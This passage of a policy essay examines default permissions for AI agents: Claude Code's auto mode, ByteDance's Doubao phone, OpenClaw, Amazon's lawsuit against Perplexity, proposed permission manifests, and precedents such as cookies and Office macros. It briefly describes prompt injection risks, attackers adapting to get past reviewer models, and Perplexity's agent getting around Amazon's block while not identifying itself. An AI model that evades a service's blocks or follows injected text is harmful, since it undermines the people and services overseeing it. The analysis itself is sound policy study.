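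The October step has the least published support. Anthropic states that its August data apply specifically to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode elsewhere. Programmers can usually undo an edit with version control, which stores earlier copies of their files, but someone using a Claude app to handle mail can't recall a message after the recipient has read it. Yan's participants resemble the users of these apps more than Anthropic's testers do, and they were fairly good at refusing when the agent asked plainly.

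Auto mode, the new default, is stricter than the old habits of users who had turned off or avoided prompts, even though they see fewer questions. It adds a reviewer to the quarter of sessions that began with prompts off, and it suspends the broad rules that many users had written to avoid prompts. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending code or passwords outside, that the reviewer should never approve.

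Work that depends on agents running without prompts could make the change harder to reverse. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and the health company Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. If Anthropic restored asking as the default, administrators could override it, but jobs that relied on the built-in setting would stop and wait for approval. Anthropic would also give up some of the extra output it advertises. These drawbacks are still small, but they will grow as customers build more around unattended agents.

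The evidence so far fits both readings. Anthropic can change the default whenever it likes, but its customers' habits and its own revenue favour reducing prompts further. This is a tendency at one company, and Codex still had the opposite default in June. A serious accident, or a legal duty to keep a person in charge, could reverse it. The strongest practical case for prompts also covers fewer actions than the original default did. A few plainly worded questions about payments, deletions or messages to strangers would interrupt people much less than a prompt for every command, and Yan's results suggest that people would answer them more carefully.

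## Agents on phones, desktops and shopping sites

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default without asking anyone, because the agent mostly works on a programmer's own files. An agent that orders groceries or replies in a group chat works inside another company's service, and that company may object even when the user has agreed. The agent can often go ahead anyway by pressing the same buttons a person would. Companies in China and the United States are now disputing whether the user's permission is enough.

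### A phone that taps for its owner

In early December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a limited-edition phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the agent reads the screen and taps buttons through a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which ByteDance could get only by working with the phone's manufacturer. Apps can't distinguish these taps from a person's. When a task needs planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step to a model on ByteDance's servers.

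With OAuth, a service can limit an agent's access or revoke it without revoking the user's. The companies whose apps ran on the Doubao phone could do neither, and no scope limited the agent to one app or one kind of data. ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, and the agent's long-term memory was off by default. But a user who asks the agent to book a restaurant may also expose any chat or bank balance that appears on the screen during the task.

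Within days, many of China's biggest apps had blocked the phone. Tencent said it had triggered the controls for high-risk activity in WeChat, its messaging app, which also handles payments and bookings. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payments arm Alipay blocked the phone too. Banks could not tell whether a customer or the agent had acted, which makes fraud harder to detect. Users also worried after a widely shared video showed someone's bank balance appearing on other devices signed in to Doubao.

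The apps' owners also had commercial reasons to object. WeChat and Alipay are each designed to keep people inside one app for shopping, travel and payments, and an agent that chooses the service for the user takes that traffic away. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, compared the phone to someone who had taken a bite of another person's cake and might want the whole cake. Alipay does accept agents on its own terms, through a portal where they can order food or use financial services. These commercial reasons don't show that the security concern was a pretext, because a company with either motive would have blocked the phone.

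The agent's access was so broad that the apps blocked the phone altogether, and its owner could lose services that are hard to live without in China. The agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones instead mainly uses interfaces that 200 leading apps have opened to it. But Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and taps like a person, presumably because some app makers will not provide an interface.

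### Accessibility permissions built for disabled users

An agent can control a phone without a deal with the manufacturer by using accessibility permissions, which Android and other systems provide for people who cannot see the screen or use their hands. These permissions let a screen reader read everything on display and let voice control press buttons for the user, and an agent needs both abilities.

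The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank affiliated with a media group, examined six smartphones with AI agents. As Sacks reports, it found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users. These permissions let the agents see bank card passwords and chat logs, and tap, long-press and swipe. Some phones switched the permissions off when the task ended. Others turned them on to hail a ride through the Didi app and left them on afterwards.

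If a phone leaves the accessibility permission on after a user asks an agent to book a taxi, the agent keeps access to the whole screen, though the user never chose this or saw a prompt. Privacy experts interviewed for the study said phones should notify users before activating accessibility features and give them a switch to control the access. Both safeguards exist in theory, but the study described the actual situation as "rather chaotic".

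Phone makers could fix the missing notice and the failure to switch off with a software update. Narrowing the permission itself is harder, because blind people need their screen readers to work in banking apps too. A rule that hid sensitive screens from every accessibility tool would shut out the people the permission was made for. A separate permission for agents would avoid this, as long as agent makers could not keep using the old one.

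Chinese regulators chose to watch the Doubao phone in use before deciding how to intervene, according to industry contacts whom Sacks met in Beijing soon after its release. By March 2026 no rule prevented other manufacturers from granting an agent the same system permission, and ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo and Vivo. A financial technology industry alliance had published preliminary guidelines on how agents should process data in financial apps. Other ideas were still proposals:

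- Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University recommended standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would detect a risky action such as a payment and hand control back to the user.
- Phones could have to process chat logs and photos on the device, without sending them to a server.
- Competition law could stop Doubao from steering users to the shop on Douyin, which ByteDance also owns.

Like the limited prompts that Yan's experiment supports, Chen's proposal would interrupt people only for serious actions. Its timing also matters, because if several manufacturers build products around full control of the screen before a standard arrives, each will have customers and revenue that depend on that control.

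### An agent on the user's own computer

OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by Peter Steinberger, raised similar concerns in early 2026. People run it on their own Mac or in a virtual environment, a simulated computer separated from the rest of the machine.

The choice between the two largely determines what the agent can reach. On a desktop computer, a program can generally open most files belonging to the person who started it, although macOS requires the user's permission for certain folders. Phones keep each app's data separate. An agent running directly on a desktop could therefore find the plumber's invoice in the downloads folder without any Gmail scope, but it could often also open the tax return saved there. In a virtual environment, it can reach only what the user puts there or connects to it.

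Security experts warned of a "lethal trifecta" in OpenClaw, which can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. This combination lets attackers steal the data through prompt injection. The AI strategist Nate Jones, whom Sacks quotes, said that a useful agent needs fairly broad permissions, which also give attackers more to exploit. That is true of an assistant meant to do everything, but it is a weaker excuse for giving broad permissions to an agent with one job, which could run in a virtual environment holding only the files for that job.

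OpenClaw's users have more control than owners of the Doubao phone, because they choose the machine, the model and the accounts it connects to. Since the code is open, anyone can also publish a version with narrower access. But this also makes a bad default harder to correct. Google moved reluctant Android developers to new permission prompts by controlling the main app store. Nobody has similar control over software that people install themselves, so a safer default in a new release protects only those who install it.

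The way an agent gets into an account or app determines who has a say in what it does there.

| How the agent gets in | Who has to agree | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | User and service | What the scope covers |
| Browser signed in as the user | User | Whatever the user can do on the site |
| Accessibility permission | User, though phones in the Nanfang test skipped the notice | Everything on the screen |
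| System permission on the Doubao phone | Phone maker and, by ByteDance's account, the user | Everything on the screen |
| Program on the user's own computer | User | Most of the user's files |

Only OAuth gives the service a formal say in whether an agent gets access. In the other cases, the service has to detect and block the agent or go to court.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court that the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that such an agent works whether or not a site's owner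 wants it to, because it uses the same links and buttons as a person.

Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, traced the company's dispute with Perplexity to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own and agreed to stop. Amazon detected Perplexity's Comet agent in August 2025 and blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

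The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each site to identify itself. Comet's string did not show that an agent was active, and Kaba accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. Perplexity had good reason not to identify the agent, because Amazon could then have blocked it easily. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon's first block.

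Kaba also argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Perplexity answered that a user's agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*.

Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, according to the news site Storyboard18. Amazon's complaint gives this some support. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* notes that one of the harms Amazon alleged was the cost of filtering out ad views generated by the agent. A shop that sells prominent positions on its pages has less to sell if software views those pages instead of people. As with the Chinese apps, though, a commercial motive doesn't make the security concern false.

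### How the courts have ruled

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a useful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the same appeals court held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that a company that carried on after a formal demand to stop was breaking the law.

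In March 2026 a district judge, who had indicated that the case was close, sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and issued an injunction barring it from doing so while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the injunction and then set it aside on 4 August. Smith reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes a person or company that intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. The agent is a tool, so the court had to decide who was using it to gain access.
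2. Accessing a computer means entering it. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon's servers.
3. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but these activities alone do not amount to entering Amazon's computers.
4. The person accessing Amazon is therefore the user, with the agent's help.

Smith distinguished Power Ventures because the court in that case had assumed access without examining it. He also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon.

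The ruling covers only "access" under these two laws, on the facts then before the court, and does not establish a general right to use agents. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether it might control the agent closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's servers itself. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The court's reasoning depends heavily on where the browser runs. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser, so a computer other than the user's would connect to the shop. The court did not decide such a case, but its reasoning gives agent makers a legal incentive to run browsers on users' own devices. That would change who counts as entering the site but not limit what the agent can do there.

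On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon and left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon shows that Perplexity's system works differently from the description the judges relied on, the August ruling may help Perplexity less.

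Amazon began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent had breached the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers agree to. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

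Under contract law, the shop's dispute is with the customer rather than the agent's maker. Customers usually accept a shop's terms without reading them, so a ban on agents in those terms works like any other default. But customers can't change the ban as they could a setting in a menu, so their only alternative is to shop elsewhere.

Amazon's and Perplexity's positions would make different defaults normal. Under Amazon's position, an agent could do nothing in a shop until its maker reached an agreement with the shop's owner. Amazon's chief executive has hinted at partnerships with outside agents, which Meta is better placed to negotiate than a small developer or an open-source project. Under Perplexity's position, the customer's login would count as permission, and the agent would start out able to do everything the customer can do, including paying with a saved card. Neither position would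 create a narrower permission, such as one to buy a single item below a set price.

### Whether agents should inherit their users' rights

In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that the law should give people access to their data and to the systems they depend on, whatever tool they use. His reason is that companies have more power than their customers. Social networks use AI to hold people's attention, and airlines use it to set the highest fare a customer will pay. An agent that filtered the feed or compared fares would give customers back some of that power, but a platform that can block agents can deny customers this protection.

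Boulos argues that existing law offers little help. Competition law addresses monopolies, but companies large and small commonly refuse outside agents. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but these platforms refuse everyone's agents. He cites Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop outside search tools such as Glean from using data in Slack, its workplace messaging service. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for agents and would benefit from a right of access.

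Boulos's argument is persuasive about a customer's own data and purchases, but weaker on the claim that an agent should be able to do whatever its user can. An agent can repeat an action hundreds of times, and hidden text can redirect it, while a person places orders slowly and may notice a fake page. Some of the harm may fall on people who never consented, such as the other members of a group chat. Boulos doesn't address these security objections.

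Services also appeal to fairness. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison supports requiring agents to identify themselves, since a business can hardly deal with a fault if it doesn't know what caused it. It is a less convincing reason to refuse agents, because a delivery company builds its own business on the restaurant's food, while a Comet user is already Amazon's customer and wants help with an ordinary purchase.

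Chaffer proposes a middle position, in which the user decides on whose behalf an agent acts and the service decides where it may act. Agents would carry credentials that work across services and show who authorized them, for what purpose and within what limits. This would give Amazon the transparency it asks for. But as long as Amazon can refuse any agent that identifies itself, agent makers have a reason to keep their agents unidentified. Mandatory identification would be easier to defend if services could refuse an agent only for stated reasons, such as a security fault. The EU has begun to limit refusals in a different way, by requiring some platforms to open access to rival AI services.

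### Agents that serve a platform

An agent with the right to act as its user may still not serve that user's interests. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which incumbent or aspiring platform companies control and design to serve their own interests. These companies already have the users, the data on how people work and the money to buy or undercut competitors. They could use an agent to favour their own products, watch people more closely and enforce their own rules on what users may do.

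Kapoor and colleagues also identify a barrier to switching agents that is separate from permissions. An agent that has worked for someone for years has built up a record of their tastes, contacts and habits, which a replacement would have to build again. A user might quickly transfer every permission to a new agent and still find it much worse. Open access to services would not remove this lock-in unless users could also transfer the old agent's record of them.

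Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which would act only in the user's interest and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could browse a platform for the user without exposing them to the platform's tracking and advertising, and compare offers from several sellers. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

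The disputes in China and the United States support the concern about control. ByteDance and Meta present their agents as working for the user, but they also run platforms that profit from directing people's attention. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, so if it can refuse outside agents, its customers could be left with only Amazon's. Either legal rule could therefore strengthen a platform, because its agent could enter other companies' services if they had to admit it, and the platform could keep other companies' agents out if it were allowed to refuse them.

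It is less clear that independent agents would succeed if the law allowed them access. OpenClaw resembles an agent advocate in that the user runs it, but the user also has to contain it and keep it up to date, which takes a lot of work. If it uses a model on another company's servers, that company still receives what the agent reads. Ad-funded services would also have a strong reason to block an advocate that avoids advertisements. Kapoor and colleagues are right that user control has to extend beyond permissions, but most people will accept an agent set up by somebody else, so they will still depend on that party's defaults.

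### A file of rules for agents

Some services would accept agents if they could limit what agents do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each website publish a file called agent-permissions.json. The file is modelled on robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994 to list the pages that automated crawlers may visit. Major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, although nothing forces them to.

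The new file would cover what an agent may do on a page. Each rule combines an action, the part of the page it applies to, and a yes or no, with optional conditions. With invented names for the buttons, a shop might publish these two rules:

```
[
  { "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": "#add-to-basket",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
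  { "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": "#place-order",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
]
```

A shopping site could let an agent add up to ten items an hour to the basket but require a person's confirmation before the agent places the order. The software that operates the agent's browser can check these rules before each click, so it doesn't rely on the model to keep track of them. Marro and colleagues have written a library that does this and a tool that generates the file of rules from plain instructions.

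The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending unsolicited messages, and can direct agents to an API or MCP server. Guidelines are more flexible than rules about buttons, but the model has to interpret them and may not comply. A malicious site could also use them for prompt injection, so the agent has to treat them as untrusted text.

Publishing a file takes much less work than building an OAuth system, so small sites might publish one. But this doesn't settle what an agent should do on the many sites that publish nothing. Crawlers treat a missing robots.txt as permission. If agents adopted the same convention, the default would be access unless the site's owner objected.

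Compliance would be voluntary. Marro and colleagues expect agent makers to cooperate to avoid being blocked, and they hope that common software libraries will check the file by default, so that developers would have to turn the check off to ignore it. The history of robots.txt partly supports this expectation. Search engines and site owners both benefit from orderly crawling, but companies that collect as much data as possible often ignore robots.txt. Do Not Track had a similar weakness, because advertisers would have lost money by obeying the signal.

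The proposal is therefore most promising where both sides gain from limited access, such as a clinic that wants agents to book appointments but not to make hundreds of requests a minute. It would do little for Amazon and Perplexity, because a file that banned shopping agents would give Perplexity nothing in return for obeying. Marro and colleagues list online shops among the sites most likely to benefit and sites funded by advertising among the least likely, and Amazon fits both categories.

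Enforcement is also difficult because a site can't judge an agent's conduct unless it recognises the agent, which was the problem that started the Amazon case. Marro and colleagues want sites to welcome agents that follow the rules and block those that don't, but publishing a file doesn't make agents identify themselves. The requirement for human confirmation is even harder to check, because confirmation happens on the user's device and the shop receives the same click whether or not the agent asked the user.

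## What the cases share and where AI agents differ

Apple ended default access to its advertising identifier in a single release, while Chrome still accepts the third-party cookies that Netscape accepted in 1994. The cases differ in who came to depend on the default and who could change it.

| Case | Who set the default | What it allowed | Who came to depend on it | Who tried to change it | How long that took | What remained |
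|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | Netscape, then other browser makers | Tracking across sites | Advertisers, publishers | IETF, Apple, Mozilla, Google | IETF failed over 14 years; Google gave up after five | Chrome accepts them; Safari and Firefox restrict them |
| Cookie banners | EU lawmakers and websites | Each site to design its own consent question | Consent-screen suppliers, advertisers | European Commission | Eight years for a failed first attempt; the second is unresolved | The banner |
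| Android installation permissions | Google | Everything an app requested, or no app | Developers, advertisers | Google | Three years for most active apps, eight for a block on new installations | Broad categories, automatic network access |
| Apple's advertising identifier | Apple | Any app to recognise a phone | Advertisers, publishers | Apple | At least six months from announcement to release | Tracking within one company's apps, some workarounds |
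| Facebook friends' data | Facebook | Apps to collect data about users' friends | App developers | Facebook | One year | Exceptions for some developers until 2018 |
| Gmail scopes | Google | Approved apps to read a whole mailbox | Mail tools, now agents | Google | A few months, for the rules on who qualifies | Scopes as broad as before |
| Claude Code prompts | Anthropic | Action only after the user's approval | Few outsiders | Anthropic | Five months from first option to new default | Asking, as an option |
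| Agents in other companies' apps and shops | ByteDance and ZTE, Perplexity | An agent to act as the user | Few so far | App owners, Amazon | Days for the apps' blocks; over a year in court so far | No settled rule |

### A sample of troublesome defaults

The table doesn't show how often early defaults last. Researchers, regulators and journalists mostly study a default after it has caused trouble, so their histories overrepresent defaults that were hard to change. When a company tightens a setting in a routine update and little breaks, the change may be recorded only in a release note.

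Chrome's 2020 change to cookie handling, Microsoft's 2022 block on Office macros and the web's move to encrypted connections help to correct for this, since each tightened a default that many websites or businesses relied on. But like the first eight cases, these three are not a random sample, because they were included for having succeeded. They also all concern security, where the people who profit most from the old setting are criminals. A weak privacy default, by contrast, often supports a lawful business that can lobby and sue.

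We can still use the two groups together to test explanations. A proposed condition for change isn't necessary if a default changed without it, and it isn't sufficient if a default stayed in place even though the condition held.

### Chrome's change to cross-site cookies

If a customer is signed in to a bank and opens a malicious page in another tab, that page can make the browser submit a transfer form to the bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the request appears to come from the customer. The IETF's draft cookie standard attributes this attack, called cross-site request forgery, to browsers supplying the user's authority for an action that somebody else chose. Prompt injection works in much the same way when an attacker chooses an action and an agent uses its mailbox token to carry it out.

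Websites can limit the risk by giving a cookie a SameSite label:

- With "Strict", the browser never sends the cookie with a request from another site.
- With "Lax", it sends the cookie when the user follows a link from another site, but not with embedded content or most forms.
- With "None", it always sends the cookie.

Browsers used to treat an unlabelled cookie as "None". Google changed Chrome to treat it as "Lax", so a site that wanted the old behaviour had to request it.

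Chrome had supported the labels since 2016. According to *SameSite Updates*, a log kept by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the new default began to reach ordinary users in the week of 17 February 2020. Google withdrew it on 3 April, resumed on 14 July and extended it to all users from 11 August. Schuh (2020), in *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July*, said Google withdrew the default to keep essential websites stable early in the pandemic. Veditz (2020), in *Cookie-related status updates*, quotes a fuller account from Google's Mike West, who wrote that the change had reached about half of ordinary users and caused "unexpected breakage".

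In *The State of the SameSite*, Khodayari and Pellegrino took 633 requests from 211 popular sites that depended on unlabelled cookies and checked in February 2021 whether they still worked. Developers had fixed 513, and 120 (19 percent) no longer worked. Of the broken requests, 93 were for advertising or tracking. Only one of the 81 requests used for signing in through another company was broken, so site owners seem to have first fixed what visitors would notice.

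In March 2021 about 81 percent of sites still had not added a label and relied on the browser's default, which now gave them some protection without any work. Among the 1,000 most popular sites, 18 percent had chosen "None". Many developers waited until the change was under way. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of 5,000 leading sites in which the share without a label fell from 98 to 90 percent between January and March 2020.

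Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, announced weeks before the SameSite rollout, failed even though it involved the same browser and many of the same cookies. The obvious difference is that advertisers could keep tracking people under the SameSite rule by adding a label to their cookies, whereas removing third-party cookies would have ended that tracking. SameSite shows that Google could make thousands of sites adapt within months, but it is weak evidence that Google could do so when the change went against its own advertising interests.

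Mozilla tried the same change in Firefox and gave up. In a bug report titled *Disable sameSite=lax by default on Nightly*, the developer tschuster wrote that there were "too many issues" to consider releasing it. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Willison (2024) explained that the change would have broken many sites unless Firefox copied an exception in Chrome. Chrome still sent an unlabelled cookie with forms from other sites for two minutes after the cookie was set, because some sign-in systems needed it. The engineer said this exception left many of the attacks possible. Mozilla instead worked on giving each site a separate cookie store.

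Chromium described the two-minute exception as temporary in November 2019. The IETF's draft of November 2026 still includes it and calls it a "temporary, transitional measure". The exception eased one change and has remained for six years after that change. It also weakens security. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that attackers could abuse sign-in services, including Google's and Facebook's, to obtain a fresh cookie and restart the two minutes. About 49 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites used one of the affected services.

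### Microsoft's block on Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Businesses use macros to automate spreadsheets and forms, and criminals email documents whose macros install ransomware. For years Office showed a warning when people opened a downloaded file with macros, but let them run the macros by clicking a button. Administrators could remove that choice on company computers, as Sophos' *Microsoft turns off the Office security it just turned on* explains, but most users had only the warning.

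In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. The change began to reach users on 12 April. In early July a customer noticed that the block had disappeared and asked about it in the comments on Microsoft's announcement, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*. Microsoft confirmed the reversal on 7 July, citing only "feedback" and promising to try again after making improvements, in a notice reproduced in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please*.

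Microsoft restored the block. Its current documentation, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, describes a banner that labels the file's source as untrusted and links to an explanation of the risk. Companies can still use macros in their own documents.

Microsoft, with macros, and Anthropic, with Claude Code, both stopped relying on prompts that people routinely clicked through. Microsoft replaced them with a fixed rule based on where a file came from, and Anthropic replaced them with a model's judgement. Macro viruses had caused visible harm since the 1990s, but Microsoft kept its default for more than twenty years before changing it over a few months.

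### Encrypted connections

Anyone who controls part of the network can read or alter a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the connection, but a website needs a certificate to use it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020.

Much of that rise came before browsers did anything stronger than label a page "Not secure". Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that has issued free certificates since 2015, now serves more than 700 million websites. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says the service played a leading role but doesn't claim all the credit. Encryption was becoming cheap and easy, and no single company had to force the change.

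Progress toward HTTPS stalled after 2020, and Google began using Chrome's default settings to address the remaining sites. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Since 2022, Google had offered a setting that makes Chrome ask for permission before connecting to an insecure site. Earlier in 2026, it turned the setting on for people who had chosen enhanced protection, and in October it did so for everyone.

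Google tested the warnings first, and the median user saw fewer than one a week, while 95 percent saw fewer than three. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site that someone visits regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because certificates for them are hard to get. So this default is stricter only where site owners have a practical alternative.

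Even widely supported security changes can be hard to carry out. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes*, Firefox stopped accepting two outdated versions of the encryption protocol in March 2020, but Mozilla then restored them so that people could reach government sites with information about COVID-19. Google is now attempting a much faster change. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates from authorities that use a particular type of key, after which Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. It is not yet known whether most sites can meet this deadline of just over three months.

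### Conditions for reversing a default

Each of five plausible conditions for reversing a default has at least one case against it.

| Proposed condition | Default changed without it | Default stayed although it held |
|---|---|---|
| One actor can enforce the change | HTTPS, until about 2020 | Third-party cookies in Chrome |
| That actor has little revenue at stake | Android installation permissions, in part | SameSite in Firefox |
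| The harm is visible | SameSite in Chrome | Office macros before 2022 |
| A working replacement exists | Third-party cookies in Safari | Cookie banners |
| The change comes in stages | Apple's advertising identifier | Third-party cookies in Chrome |

**Enforcement.** A company that controls the software may not want to use that power to change a default, as Google's retreat on cookies shows. Controlling a browser also doesn't give a company control over websites. Mozilla could change Firefox, but if a bank's sign-in page then failed, the customer could open Chrome. Google faced less of this risk because site owners had more reason to fix their pages for the most widely used browser. HTTPS shows that a default can also weaken without an enforcer if the alternative becomes cheap enough, though moving the last few percent of visits required one.

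**Revenue** explains the contrast between Apple and Google better than any other condition. It doesn't explain Firefox's failure with SameSite, where compatibility was the obstacle. Android is a partial exception, because Google ended automatic access for apps even though many of them carried advertising, a business in which it has a stake. But Google left the advertising identifier and network access unchanged, so the changes may have cost it little revenue.

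**Visible harm** is the condition with the weakest support. Hardly any users could have described cross-site request forgery, and Facebook withdrew access to friends' data before the scandal that made that access famous. Macros and cookie banners were notorious for years while their defaults stayed in place. A scandal may still affect timing, as it probably did when Google restricted access to Gmail in 2018.

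**Replacement.** A company can change a default without offering a replacement when others bear the loss, as Apple did when it blocked third-party cookies without giving advertisers an equivalent. A replacement matters much more when the change would break something the company's own users need. Chrome's exception for private addresses is good evidence of this, because the company, browser and date were the same for public and private addresses, and only the availability of certificates differed. In Europe, a browser signal could replace many cookie banners, but no law requires websites to obey it.

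**Staging.** A gradual rollout let Google find failures caused by its SameSite change before they reached everyone. It can also give opponents time. Android developers used a three-year transition to keep collecting data, and Google repeatedly postponed its plan to block third-party cookies, then abandoned it. Apple avoided both outcomes by making its change in one release. This was less risky than it would have been for sign-in cookies because apps kept working.

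Reversal seems most likely when a company can enforce the change, would lose little by it, and leaves a way to keep the functions its users notice. This combination fits most of the cases, but it was easy to find once the outcomes were known. Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often occur together.

The successful changes also show that a rollback is weak evidence of lock-in. Google and Microsoft each withdrew a stricter default within three months of releasing it, and both later reinstated it. Someone studying macros on 7 July 2022, during Microsoft's rollback, might have concluded that business customers had made the old default permanent.

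### Differences that could weaken the comparison

Vendors can change an agent's default remotely, and Anthropic has done so for several plans in one day. Browser vendors could already change defaults remotely. When Firefox restored the old encryption versions in 2020, a Mozilla engineer noted that such a change normally took weeks but could reach users "over a few hours". Google could also change SameSite handling remotely, but most of the delay came from waiting for websites to adapt. Fast updates therefore help more with changing an agent's approval prompts than with changing a mailbox scope that outside tools depend on.

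Automated review is a more substantial difference. A cookie or an Android permission either gives access or doesn't, while a model can judge each action an agent attempts. Anthropic's tests are evidence that, in coding, this works better than people approving actions inattentively. The idea that review will make early defaults easier to improve is conjecture. If a reviewer catches most misuse of a broad grant, companies may see less reason to replace it with a narrow one. The remaining risk could still be serious. Michael and Roesner cite research in which attackers adapted their methods to get past such models.

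Few firms supply the leading agents, so a decision by one of them can reach a large share of users. The five prominent products Michael and Roesner selected came from two companies, although their selection doesn't measure the market. The effect of this concentration on defaults is also conjecture. Two companies dominated browsers in 1997, and both kept third-party cookies on. Having few suppliers makes it easier for them to coordinate a change, but also to refuse one together. Neither effect applies to an open-source agent such as OpenClaw.

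### Differences that could strengthen it

Cookies mostly reveal information, while agents can also send messages, spend money and delete files, so agents can do more harm. Whether this makes a permissive default last longer is conjecture, and serious accidents could speed up a correction. Macros are the closest precedent because they also act with the user's authority on content from strangers, and their history suggests that a correction can come very late.

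Agents also combine permissions from several companies. An agent might read an invoice through Gmail, find the supplier in a browser and pay with a saved card. Existing products work across services like this. If one company narrows its permission, the agent can still use the others. The need for companies to coordinate may slow reform, which is conjecture, but SameSite offers some support. Chrome made its two-minute exception because of sign-in systems that worked across sites, where a stricter rule for one site's cookies could stop a sign-in that began on another.

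The last difference is that some companies, including a few of Anthropic's customers, have started to build work routines around unattended agents. This practice is documented, but any claim about how hard it would be to undo is conjecture. In the earlier cases, businesses' dependence on the old defaults delayed stricter ones but did not stop them. Google let administrators keep the old cookie behaviour until at least July 2021, and Microsoft withdrew its stricter default for macros only temporarily.

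Businesses in the earlier cases could adapt mostly through one-off work, such as labelling a cookie or marking a source of documents as trusted. A company that returned to human approval would have to pay someone to review the agent's requests every night. That recurring expense is a good reason to expect more resistance than website owners showed in 2020.

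## Where a default can be changed and which policy levers apply

Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and it has become hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

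Sacks suggests that Chinese regulators may have held back on the Doubao phone to create a test case, which gave them evidence but also gave manufacturers time to build similar products.

Companies that use agents face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62 percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells tools for restricting access, so it has an interest in this view.

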